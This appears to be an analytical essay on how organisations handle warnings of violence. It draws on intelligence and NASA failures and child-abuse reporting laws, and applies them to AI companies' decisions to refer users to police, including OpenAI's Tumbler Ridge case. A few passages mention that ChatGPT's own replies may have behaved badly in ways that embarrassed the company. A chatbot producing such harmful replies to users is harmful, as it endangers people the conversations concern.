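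A later audit by the Justice Department's inspector general, DOJ OIG (2024), examined how the FBI handled tips about sexual offences against children. RedState's *Inspector General Exposes FBI's Mishandling of Child Abuse Investigations in Damning Report* (2024) quotes its passage on a complaint about the trafficking of minors, which the tip centre passed to a field office in May 2022. FBI policy required the centre to speak to the field office as well, but the auditors found no evidence that it had. The first investigative steps in the file came about five and eight months after the complaint. The case shows that a tip could still lose its urgency between the centre and a field office four years after Parkland, though one case can't show how often this happened.

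The FBI also has trouble finding its own mistakes at the next stage, where agents assess possible threats. A DOJ OIG audit (2020) reported that 6% of threat assessments were deficient, and that nearly 40% of those had gone unaddressed for 18 months. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, found that the bureau relies on staff to report their own breaches of its assessment policy. Staff cannot report an omission from a hand-off if they did not notice it, and the FBI acknowledges that relying on self-reports probably produces an undercount.

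### What an escalated case should carry

An escalation note should start with the user's own words, with dates and enough of the surrounding conversation to make sense of them. Where the chatbot's replies affect the meaning, the reviewer should include those too. The decision-maker can then disagree with the reviewer about what the user meant.

The reviewer should also give a probability, because words such as "credible" and "concerning" mean different things to different readers. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office, learned this after a 1951 report called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He had meant odds of about 65%, but the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase gave him figures from 20% to 80%. A number also lets a reviewer raise an alarm without predicting an attack. Wohlstetter, whom the CIA reviewer quotes, thought analysts avoided bold assertions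 because an enemy can almost always reverse its moves. A user can change his mind too, but that wouldn't prove a reviewer's estimate of 3% wrong.

The next item is the best innocent explanation, with the evidence against it. If Tyler had told the privates that he was expecting a dozen bombers, they might have corrected him. Writing the explanation down lets everyone who knows the case correct it. It also protects the user, because a reviewer alarmed by a chat has to look seriously for a harmless reading.

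The note should list related accounts and earlier flags, and mark the ones the reviewer has not read. The Washington investigator's assessment would have been more useful if he had known that he had not searched the database that held Hasan's messages, and had written that down.

Finally, the reviewer should name the fact that would change the decision. Washington told San Diego that it would reassess Hasan if additional information emerged, but this didn't commit anyone to look for that information. Aulaqi had replied to Hasan twice. If Washington had said that a reply would make it reconsider, that would have led someone to check for one.

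A decision-maker also needs to know what the reviewer wants and by when. Here is an invented case, as a hurried reviewer might summarise it:

> An adult male user has discussed violence at a former workplace over several days. Some content appears to be creative writing, and there is no specific plan. The user has prior enforcement on file. My concern is low to moderate, and I am escalating this for awareness.

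A better note on the same user takes longer to write:

> I need a decision by Thursday evening on a non-emergency report to the police. The user lost his warehouse job in March and blames his supervisor, Dale. On Monday he wrote: "Dale gets in at six and he's on his own till half past. Friday's his last day before leave." He has not mentioned a weapon. The best innocent explanation is that he is writing a thriller. He has drafted two chapters about a killing in a warehouse, but neither has a character called Dale, and Monday's message was not part of a draft. In April we banned an account with the same payment card for threatening a colleague. I have read the flagged messages on that account but not the rest. I put the chance that he will attack someone at about 3%. I would drop the case if an earlier draft contained Dale and his six o'clock start. I would ask for an emergency report if he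 had a gun or wrote that he was going there on Friday.

The short version contains nothing false, but "no specific plan" is the reviewer's conclusion, and a reader can't tell from it that the user has mentioned a person, a place and a time. "Prior enforcement" could mean a ban for spam. "Escalating for awareness" includes no request for action, much like the email that forwarded the Phoenix memo to Portland.

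With the longer note, the decision-maker can also apply the referral rule. A 3% case would exceed the minimum of about 1% in the earlier example, where referrals work one time in ten. Someone who thinks 3% is too high can explain why, and the disagreement will be about Dale instead of the word "moderate".

The best evidence for a fixed format comes from hospitals. Amy Starmer and colleagues, in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), followed nine hospitals that taught junior doctors a standard way to hand over patients. Medical errors fell by 23%. The hospitals also trained and observed the doctors, so the format may account for only part of the drop. Hospital staff also learn fairly quickly whether a patient has got worse, while a reviewer may never find out what happened to a user.

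Full notes take time to write, so companies can save them for the cases that need them. In the earlier example of 50,000 flagged accounts, about 1,000 cases reach the second review and 56 reach the third. At 20 minutes each, full notes would take about 336 hours for the second review and 19 hours for the third. A quotation and a probability might be enough for the second review.

A detailed note can still mislead, because the reviewer chooses what to quote. An investigator who badly wants a referral can quote the user's worst sentence and omit the joke that followed it. The decision-maker should therefore be able to open the conversation and read the messages around the quotation.

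## Why leaders set aside warnings that reach them

A decision-maker can see the whole conversation and still not believe the warning. Israel's army failed to foresee two major attacks, fifty years apart, though both times junior intelligence staff had warned their superiors that the enemy was preparing to attack.

### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, starting a war that killed more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, blamed the surprise mainly on military intelligence and its "obdurate adherence" to an assumption called "the conception". On this assumption, Egypt would not start a war until its air force could strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and Syria would not attack without Egypt.

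The assumption that Egypt would not attack without a stronger air force had once made sense, because Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967. By 1973 Egypt had settled on a plan that did not need one, a limited advance across the Suez Canal protected by anti-aircraft missiles. Israeli analysts kept interpreting what they saw by the old assumption.

Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command, disagreed with them. He submitted reports on 1 and 3 October, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. He argued that Egypt's exercises along the canal disguised preparations for an all-out assault, as Jones and Pinfold recount in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (2025). His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, did not forward the reports to headquarters, so the army's leaders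 never had the chance to consider them. Gedalia also left Siman-Tov's conclusion out of the command's own assessment, because headquarters had already decided that Egypt was holding an exercise.

Headquarters had plenty of other warnings. The Agranat Commission found that analysts explained an unprecedented build-up as a defensive deployment in Syria and an exercise in Egypt. On 5 October they still rated the probability of war as "low" and even "lower than low". Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had promised the army enough notice to call up its reserves, and the army had based its defence plans on that promise. At about 4.30 the next morning he announced that war would begin at 18:00, but it began at about 14:00.

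Analysts can dismiss a lot of evidence if they judge each piece separately, as FBI headquarters did with Moussaoui. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an attack in a given week is 1%, and analysts see six signs, each three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. An analyst who considers each sign alone never puts the chance of an attack above about 3%. One who combines them starts from odds of 1 to 99 and multiplies by three six times, which gives 729 to 99, or about 88%.

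That multiplication works only if the signs are independent. A large exercise produces troop movements, bridging equipment and ammunition convoys, so six such signs may be little more evidence than one. Analysts learn most from a sign that an exercise would not produce.

Before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Yoel Ben-Porat, who ran the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, noticed that Egyptian activity around the Gulf of Suez had spread beyond the area of a military exercise. According to Cohen (2014), he told the Agranat Commission that he had asked Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, to call up 100 to 150 reservists, partly to test whether the activity was only an exercise. Zeira refused, saying that the task of intelligence was to "protect the nerves of the country".

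Zeira nevertheless had a serious defence. Egypt had massed troops in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973 without attacking. He testified that an officer who sees this for the fourth time takes it "as data of a drill", according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. Egypt also kept its secret well. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur* reports that Israel later questioned 281 captured Egyptian officers and found that only 18 had known of the attack two days beforehand. Even if Israel had overheard most of the others, it would have heard men who believed they were on an exercise.

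Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, had a different reason for holding back. According to Israel National News, he said he had told the chief of staff that a call-up would mean war and that others might use it to accuse Israel of aggression. He could have worried about this whether or not he thought an attack was likely.

The commission said Zeira could not stay in his post, but it cleared Dayan, who had followed the advice he received. It also recommended ending the appointment of the chief of staff, David Elazar. It thought Elazar should have proposed calling up some reserves at the start of the week before the war, and many more by the morning of 5 October, even though the enemy's intentions were still unclear. That criticism holds even if Zeira's estimate was reasonable, because Elazar could have prepared for a war he thought unlikely.

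### The plan called Jericho Wall

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, sent thousands of fighters into Israel, and the attackers killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had found an outline of the plan in 2018 and a much fuller version in May 2022, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings, missed chances to prevent Oct. 7*. The plan, which the army code-named Jericho Wall, described how Hamas would overrun the bases and communities near Gaza but gave no date. After reading it in 2022, the army's Gaza Division wrote that it was "not yet possible to determine" whether Hamas had fully accepted the plan, according to The New York Times' *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*.

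In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, known in press accounts as V, warned that Hamas had held a day-long exercise resembling the plan. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, told her it was a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. She replied that Hamas had designed the plan to start a war and that it was "not just a raid on a village", according to The Washington Times (2023).

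Others in the correspondence took her more seriously. One officer replied that he was "totally shocked", and a Gaza Division assessment called the exercise "another step towards" Jericho Wall, according to Israel National News. But an officer could agree that Hamas was taking steps towards such an attack and still think it was years away.

V. wrote again shortly before the attack. In an email quoted in Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024), she said that Hamas had forces trained to carry out the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". The Jerusalem Post reports that Amidror thought a raid unlikely and put off the discussion until after Sukkot, a week-long holiday. Hamas attacked as the holiday period was ending.

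The plan seemed far-fetched partly because officers were comparing it with a much smaller worst case. Southern Command's worst case was about 70 attackers crossing at two places, according to Zitun in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, and about 5,000 came. Some senior officers who reviewed the plan in its last year didn't know that Hamas had been working on it since at least 2018, Ynet reports. People familiar with the inquiry's discussions thought Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known this.

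Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, learned of the plan only after the war had started, although he had previously run both military intelligence and Southern Command. Nobody had told him about it, so the warning failed to reach him rather than being disbelieved.

### What the army's inquiries found

The army published its main findings in February 2025. One inquiry concluded that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". That conclusion is very hard to reconcile with V.'s emails, but it makes more sense given that the army's first inquiries did not cover the intelligence on Jericho Wall at all, as Fabian reports in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel on Hamas attack*. According to Zitun, the army also found no evidence of negligence among intelligence officers, although it counted at least ten warning signs over two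 years.

A panel of former senior officers led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed these inquiries and judged many of them inadequate. In November 2025 it concluded that Israel already had intelligence that "could and should have led to an alert", according to the official summary quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. The army's new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed several senior officers that month and appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to find out how the army had handled Jericho Wall.

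In July 2026, while still investigating, Numa said that "we failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas", according to Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* (2026). Witnesses told his panel that only two or three fairly junior staff, including V., had insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. In September 2023 the army had set up "red teams", groups that challenge an organisation's assumptions. These teams largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas's leader did not want a war.

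Numa can examine only military officials. By October 2026 the government still had not set up a state commission of inquiry, which could question politicians, according to The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7*.

### Three causes of disbelief

Leaders may set a warning aside because they hold a belief that makes each new sign look harmless. They may have a stake in not acting, such as a policy to protect or an embarrassment to avoid. Or they may weigh the evidence sensibly and still be wrong. All three lead to the same decision, and after a disaster hindsight bias makes the third hard to believe. An inquiry therefore needs evidence of how the leaders reasoned at the time and how they treated other warnings.

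| Cause | What the leader's papers from the time would contain | How the leader would have treated similar warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed belief | One harmless explanation for every sign, with no answer to the facts that don't fit | Dismissed them even when acting was cheap |
| Stake in not acting | Concern about embarrassment or policy, or a new objection each time someone answers the last | Dismissed them mainly when acting would hurt the leader or the organisation |
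| Reasonable judgement | An estimate of the danger, and the facts that would change it | Acted on the stronger ones and was usually right about the rest |

The evidence that Zeira held a fixed belief in 1973 is strong. Ben-Porat offered him an easy way to test the exercise theory, and a leader weighing the evidence would normally want the result. Three earlier false alarms made Zeira's estimate more reasonable, but they gave him no reason to refuse the test. A stake could also explain the refusal, since calling up even a few reservists might have alarmed the public. But Zeira had also resisted the evidence in his written assessments, where taking it seriously would not have alarmed anyone.

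The causes are harder to separate in 2023. Jones and Pinfold argue that the intelligence agencies deferred to the assumptions and priorities of the Prime Minister's Office, which wanted to manage the conflict with Hamas. An officer who took Jericho Wall seriously would have been suggesting that this policy was failing. This is evidence that officers had a stake in dismissing the warning, though they might also have accepted the policy because they believed its premises.

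Jones and Pinfold also offer contrary evidence. The producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television drama about undercover agents, rejected as implausible a script in which Hamas stormed the border fence. They had no policy to protect, so the belief that such an attack was implausible must have been common among people with no stake in defending it.

The belief was not necessarily reasonable just because many people shared it. The red teams' agreement proves little if they had learned about Hamas from the same assessments as everyone else. The small number of dissenters doesn't show that the belief was reasonable either, because a senior officer who counted heads would have given V., who had studied the exercise closely, the same weight as someone who had merely heard about it.

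What Israel's politicians knew is uncertain. Jones and Pinfold, writing in April 2025, had seen no evidence that political leaders had heard of the plan, but Ynet has since reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu learned of it in 2018. Until that is settled, it is too early to argue about why he disbelieved the plan.

### Applying the test to an AI company

A trust and safety team needs a strong initial belief that a case is harmless, because nearly all of its cases are. The belief becomes dangerous when a manager uses one explanation for every detail, including those it doesn't fit. In the invented case of the warehouse worker, writing a thriller explains the two violent chapters, but it doesn't explain why a real supervisor's hours come up. A manager who answers "he writes fiction" to both has stopped weighing the evidence.

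Companies also have several reasons not to refer someone, and only some of them are troubling forms of self-interest. The decision should take into account the user's privacy, since losing it is part of the harm of a false alarm, but not the company's embarrassment, which has no bearing on whether anyone is in danger. An inquiry will have difficulty telling these motives apart because an employee worried about embarrassment can make the same arguments as a colleague who sincerely cares about privacy.

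The public evidence about OpenAI's decision of June 2025 fits all three causes. Whoever decided may have assumed that Van Rootselaar was venting, may have had the motive that the plaintiffs allege and OpenAI denies, or may have read the chats carefully and seen too little in them. It is also possible that nobody disbelieved the warning and the case simply fell short of the written test. OpenAI's records could separate these explanations:

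- The investigators' recommendation, if they made one, and the reply to it. A reply that ignored their most worrying facts would suggest a fixed belief. One that answered those facts would suggest a considered judgement.
- Messages among the people who decided, from before the decision. If they discussed the press or ChatGPT's own replies, that would be evidence of a stake. Explanations written after the attack are worth far less, because everyone involved now has something to defend.
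- The criteria and training material in force that month, which would show whether a reviewer could have believed the danger and still had to close the case.
- The files on other escalated cases from 2025, including the roughly ten that The Wall Street Journal says staff discussed at one meeting.

The other cases are most useful for testing the allegation about motive. Investigators could pair cases of similar seriousness, comparing those in which ChatGPT refused to help with those in which its replies would have embarrassed OpenAI. If OpenAI referred the first kind much more often, the most likely explanation would be that its interest in avoiding embarrassment influenced its decisions. But OpenAI reportedly made so few referrals that year that a difference of two or three cases could easily be chance. It has made more referrals recently, but they don't help much, because since the shooting,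 missing a threat has been more embarrassing than revealing such replies.

American courts generally let a company withhold confidential legal advice, so if OpenAI's legal department gave the decisive reason, the plaintiffs might never see it.

### Can organisations prevent such failures?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent about it, and reforms made after a disaster weaken over time. He blamed major failures mostly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Better intelligence collection and reporting can't do much about that.

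Betts also found that each of the usual remedies was impractical or created new problems. Worst-case analysis, for example, raises so many alarms that leaders stop listening. After the 1973 attack, Israel set up a devil's advocate unit to argue against the prevailing view, but it did not prevent the surprise attack of 2023. Punishment also has side effects. Israel removed officers after both attacks, and their successors have good reason to warn too often, whereas criticism had led the Homeland Security collectors to warn too seldom.

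Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, objected that scholars who blamed noise, rivalry and sceptical superiors for warning failures had mostly studied failures. If those conditions were also present before attacks that governments foiled, they can't explain why other attacks succeeded. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared failures with successes. He found that general warnings of danger were common in both and seldom led to action. Governments stopped attacks when they had specific warnings about a plot and leaders were receptive to them.

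One of his pairs is Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway, six months later. American codebreakers in Hawaii believed that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, but officials in Washington doubted it. The codebreakers had the base at Midway report in an uncoded radio message that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, a Japanese message said that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who trusted his intelligence officer, had his carriers waiting when the Japanese arrived. The uncoded message was the kind of simple test that Zeira turned down.

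Dahl's comparison also has weaknesses. Some foiled plots would have come to nothing anyway, so counting them as successes gives too much credit to the people who stopped them. Calling leaders "receptive" can also be circular, if the only proof is that they acted. And receptivity may be hard to create on purpose, because the disaster at Pearl Harbor did the most to change American minds between December 1941 and June 1942.

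Jericho Wall fits both theories. The warning was specific about everything except the date, and the officer who received it was not receptive, so Dahl would expect a failure. Betts would reply that he never promised that his reforms would supply receptive leaders. They disagree about how much an organisation can do to produce such leaders. Dahl has the better evidence that failure isn't the rule, since governments do foil attacks, but Betts points out that reforms decay, so a company shaken by one case may not stay alert.

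If Betts is right, an AI company should expect to miss some threats under any procedure and should ask what new errors each reform will cause. If it loosens its escalation criteria after an attack, it should measure the additional false alarms from the first day. *Enemies of Intelligence*, a CIA review of Betts's later book of the same name, also warns that a "zero defects" standard hinders useful reform. But even if some failures are inevitable, a company can't use that to excuse a particular one.

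Dahl's findings pose a different problem for a company. It usually lacks specific warnings, and if it waits for them before making a referral, it may be waiting for facts that only the police could uncover.

Companies have more control over how receptive decision-makers are to warnings, and they can measure this without waiting for an attack. The decision-maker could write down a first view of each escalated case, then hear from the investigator and record a final view. If a decision-maker never changes their view in a hundred cases, it would be worth having someone else read a sample of them, although the decision-maker may have excellent judgement.

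## Who may refer a case and who may block it

A company that can't count on a receptive leader can make fewer cases depend on one by assigning decision rights. These specify who may refer a case, or stop a referral, without anyone else's consent. If the plaintiffs are right that OpenAI's investigators wanted to call the police in June 2025, the outcome depended on whose opinion counted as well as on the written test.

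### Five ways to divide the decision

Under leadership approval, the most cautious arrangement, an investigator recommends a referral and a senior manager decides. If they disagree, the case closes. Under investigator authority, the investigator calls the police and tells the manager afterwards, so the manager cannot block the call. A two-to-close rule lets either of two readers refer a case but requires both to agree before closing it, so a disagreement leads to a referral.

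A company can also send disagreements to an officer whose pay and promotion don't depend on the managers involved. Or it can still require leadership approval but set a deadline, after which the investigator may go ahead if nobody has answered. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar rule for new drugs, which lets a company start testing a drug on people 30 days after applying unless the agency objects.

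In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which every level must approve a project with organisations in which any one unit can accept it. Requiring every level's approval keeps out more bad projects, but also more good ones.

At the invented company with 50,000 flagged accounts, 5.6 real threats and 50 harmless users remain after two reviews. Suppose any careful reader would refer 70% of the real threats and 10% of the harmless users, and readers make mistakes independently. If leadership must approve, two people have to favour a referral, which happens for 49% of real threats. Under the two-to-close rule, the company misses a real threat only if both readers miss it, which happens 9% of the time. For the deadline, suppose the manager leaves 30% of recommendations unanswered.

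| Arrangement (invented figures) | If the two disagree | Attackers referred, of 5.6 | Harmless users referred, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership approval | The case closes | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Investigator authority | The investigator's view stands | 3.9 | 5 |
| Two to close | The company refers | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| Independent officer | The officer decides | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Approval with a deadline | The case closes if the manager objects in time | 3.1 | 1.9 |

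Replacing leadership approval with investigator authority catches 1.2 more attackers and raises 4.5 more false alarms, or about four for each additional attacker. Then moving to the two-to-close rule adds false alarms at the same rate. Both rates are much lower than that of dropping the third review altogether, which gave the company 18 false alarms for each additional attacker.

Adding an independent officer reduces both errors compared with a lone investigator, because the company errs only when two people make the same mistake. Breast screening offers some evidence. In many programmes, two radiologists read each X-ray and a third opinion settles disagreements. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts reviewed the studies in 2008 and found that this method detected more cancers than a single reader did and called back fewer women for further tests.

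The deadline helps when managers are slow. If silence meant refusal, the same manager would pass on only 1.9 attackers' cases instead of 3.1, though there would also be about 1.5 fewer false alarms. But a busy manager could defeat the deadline by refusing everything on the last afternoon, so the company should require a reason for each refusal.

All these figures depend on the readers making different mistakes. If every reader misreads a case in the same way, the five arrangements give the same result. People also adapt to the rules. Investigators may stop recommending referrals to a manager who always refuses, and they may recommend more freely if they know that someone will check their work.

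A manager with a stake in not acting is a worse problem than a careless one, because the biased manager's errors are concentrated in certain kinds of cases, such as those where the chatbot's own replies would embarrass the company. Leadership approval doesn't protect against this, but the two-to-close rule does, as does the independent officer if the officer doesn't share that stake.

Another approval step can help a company interpret a user's chats, but it can't supply facts that nobody at the company has. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. OpenAI's staff could not have learned this by discussing her account for longer.

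### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen in the cold. They opposed any launch below 53°F, the seal temperature at the coldest previous launch. Forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing overnight.

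In practice, the contractor Thiokol could block the Challenger launch. NASA's managers challenged the evidence for its recommendation not to launch. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, one of them said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol's engineers could not block the launch of Challenger. The company's staff left the call with NASA for about half an hour, and a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided in favour of launching. They did not ask the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. The NASA officials who had the final say over the launch had never heard about the engineers' objections.

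Contractors normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that this time it was "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the shuttle was not ready. The engineers couldn't prove that, because hot gas had leaked past the seals most severely at the 53°F launch but had also leaked at 75°F. The managers could not have proved that the launch was safe either, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose.

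In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan was less critical of the managers. She argued that NASA's culture required hard data for any technical claim, and that the managers were following its rules when they asked for more data. If she is right, ordinary habits can shift the burden of proof in an organisation without anyone intending to suppress a warning.

An AI company should be careful about simply shifting the burden of proof back. Delaying a launch would have cost NASA money and put it behind schedule, whereas a needless referral harms a person who may have done nothing wrong. A manager also can't prove that a user is harmless, so a company that required such proof would refer almost everybody. Under a fairer rule, the investigator would have to give specific reasons for concern, and anyone who wanted to block the referral would then have to answer them.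 A directive already requires American intelligence officials to justify a decision not to warn someone in danger.

A company also has to decide which person holds the right to refer a case. Giving it to "the investigations team" may achieve little if the team's head can change its recommendation, as Thiokol's managers did, before anyone else sees it.

### NASA's separate chain of authority

NASA lost a second shuttle on 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers ended up "having to prove that the situation was unsafe", much as Thiokol's had 17 years earlier.

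The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. It wanted NASA headquarters to fund this authority directly, and its staff to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. If one of them disagrees with a project manager, each side can take the dispute up its own chain of command, as far as NASA's administrator. The manager may sometimes proceed at risk in the meantime, but the next level of the technical authority must know.

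In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, and Discovery returned safely. The two officials had not taken their objections further because the crew could have sheltered in the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle.

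The new arrangement brought the engineers' objection to the person making the decision, which hadn't happened in 1986, but it did not give them a veto. An AI company could do the same by letting an independent officer take a disputed case directly to the chief executive. That would work poorly if the chief executive had a stake in not referring the case.

It is hard to say how much the technical authority has improved safety. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but NASA had lost two crews in the first 113 flights, and even at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and started inspecting the shuttle for damage in orbit, and those changes may account for some or all of any improvement.

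### Mandated reporters of child abuse

California in effect gives investigator authority to teachers, doctors and many other professionals who work with children. These mandated reporters must contact the police or a child welfare agency when they reasonably suspect abuse, and telling a supervisor doesn't fulfil the duty.

The statute, as CHILD USA reproduces it, makes these duties individual and adds that "No supervisor or administrator may impede or inhibit" them. Nobody may punish a person for making a report. A supervisor who obstructs a report faces up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 11166.01*. If the abuse results in death or serious injury, the maximum rises to a year and $5,000. A person who fails to make a required report commits a misdemeanour with the same basic penalty of six months or $1,000, or both, according to Child Welfare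 Information Gateway's *Penalties for Failure to Report and False Reporting of Child Abuse* (2019).

The statute also lets mandated reporters who know about the same case agree that one of them will report it. Any of the others who learns that this person has not reported it must then do so. Such a rule would suit a case that a dozen employees have discussed, because none of them could assume that a colleague had dealt with it.

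Pennsylvania's experience shows why California does not let staff meet their duty to report by telling a superior. In 2001 a graduate assistant at Penn State University saw Jerry Sandusky, a retired football coach, with a boy in a shower. He told the head coach, who told two administrators, who discussed it with the university's president. None of them called the authorities. State law at the time let an institution's staff meet their duty by notifying the person in charge, who was then supposed to report. After a jury convicted Sandusky of abusing ten boys, the state changed the law to require staff to report directly.

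The best evidence on what a reporting duty achieves comes from Western Australia, which in 2009 began requiring doctors, nurses, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse. Ben Mathews and colleagues (2016) compared the years before and after. Reports from these professions rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, and the cases investigators confirmed rose from 160 to 327. For each additional confirmed case, the authorities received about ten additional unconfirmed reports.

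That is a real gain, but it came with many unconfirmed reports. An unconfirmed report isn't always a false alarm, though. Some of the increase may have come from the training and publicity that accompanied the law. The study measured the effect of a duty to report, so it can't show how many supervisors had been blocking reports before, or how much a ban on interference would achieve by itself.

An AI company could adopt the ban on interference without the criminal penalties. An investigator who risks jail for closing a case, but faces no penalty for referring an innocent user, will refer too many users. The investigator also knows only what a user typed, whereas mandated reporters often know the child. A referral from the investigator may send armed officers, while a social worker may respond to a mandated reporter.

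No such law protects OpenAI's investigators. Bot Mutiny describes a dispute over a duty to warn, but that dispute is about what the company owed to others. A law on the Californian model would instead place a duty on the employee who read the chats and make it an offence for an executive to obstruct that employee.

### Who decides at AI companies

Some of OpenAI's descriptions suggest that its reviewers could refer cases themselves. In August 2025, two months after the company closed the Tumbler Ridge case, it wrote that a small team reviewed conversations about harming others and was "authorized to take action" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). The news report in the AI Incident Database describes reviewers who "are able to refer" a case to the police if they find an imminent risk of serious physical harm.

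That is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report that some of the employees who debated Van Rootselaar's posts saw them as red flags. If any reviewer could refer a case alone, one of the worried employees could have called the police. Perhaps reviewers could refer only the cases that clearly met the threshold, and had to pass doubtful ones upward. Or "able to refer" may have meant only that they could start the process. OpenAI has not explained which.

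Kwon, the chief strategy officer, oversees both the investigators and the legal department. He told Bond that the two teams define the standards for referrals and apply them to "really difficult and complex situations". He did not say who decides when the teams disagree. Presumably he does, or someone he has chosen.

An advantage of this structure is that one executive can hear both the investigator's concern about violence and the lawyer's concern about privacy. But an investigator who loses the argument has no separate reporting chain to appeal to, and the executive who decides it is also responsible for the company's strategy. Nothing in Kwon's account suggests that he or anyone else misused this position.

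In their September complaints, the plaintiffs allege a different chain, in which Lehane, the head of global affairs, and Altman approve decisions about referrals. If so, investigators would need approval from people whose job includes protecting the company's image, and would face the most resistance in cases where ChatGPT had behaved badly. Kwon denied that Lehane took part in the June decision, and OpenAI denied in its December motion that Altman did, according to EconoTimes.

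British Columbia's suit, which blames Altman and other leaders, cites whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The lawsuit and the newspaper's report may therefore rest on the same people and shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations.

If the plaintiffs are right that the investigators recommended a referral, either investigator authority or a two-to-close rule would have led OpenAI to tell the police in June 2025. An independent officer might or might not have referred the case. A deadline would not have changed the outcome if, as the plaintiffs allege, leadership answered and said no. If the employees themselves concluded that the case did not meet the standard for reporting to the police, as Fortune reported, only the two-to-close rule could have led to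 a referral, and only if one of the dissenters had been a designated reader.

Anthropic discloses even less about who decides on referrals. In the Florida case, the arrest report attributes the referral to the human review team, and the woman faced a felony charge within four days of her first message, according to Constantin. The reviewers may have authority to refer such cases on their own, or a manager may have approved the referral quickly and the deputies left that out of the report.

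Anthropic took from Friday to Tuesday to report the August threat against its chief executive. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* recounts that a spokesperson called this "our safeguards process working as intended". Four days is a long time for a threat involving a named target and a rifle. The delay might have come from a slow chain of approval, the weekend, or the time it took someone to notice the message.

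The San Francisco Focal found that Anthropic reported threats that its own security staff doubted. This also suggests that one sceptic there can't block a referral, at least when the threat is against the company's own people.

A company could state in two sentences which job carries the authority to refer a case and which jobs carry the authority to stop it, without revealing anything about a user. OpenAI could do this in the safety report it has promised for early 2027, which will explain how it investigates and responds to violence. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to particular measures and can decide for itself which findings are meaningful.

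### Limits on front-line authority

Managers have a good reason to keep referrals under their control, because different investigators will treat similar users differently and some will report too much. Evidence from other fields supports both concerns. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales and two colleagues found that one judge in a Miami court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%, though both were trained judges applying the same law. Western Australia's figures show how quickly reports can multiply when more people are required to make them.

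A referral can seriously harm a user even before anyone tests the accusation. Rijo reports that the Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI referred spent 54 days in custody. On his release, the authorities fitted him with an electronic bracelet and barred him from approaching his son. He denies guilt. If he is innocent, one employee's misreading could have put him through this, but the boy could have died if the farmer is guilty and one employee had hesitated to refer him.

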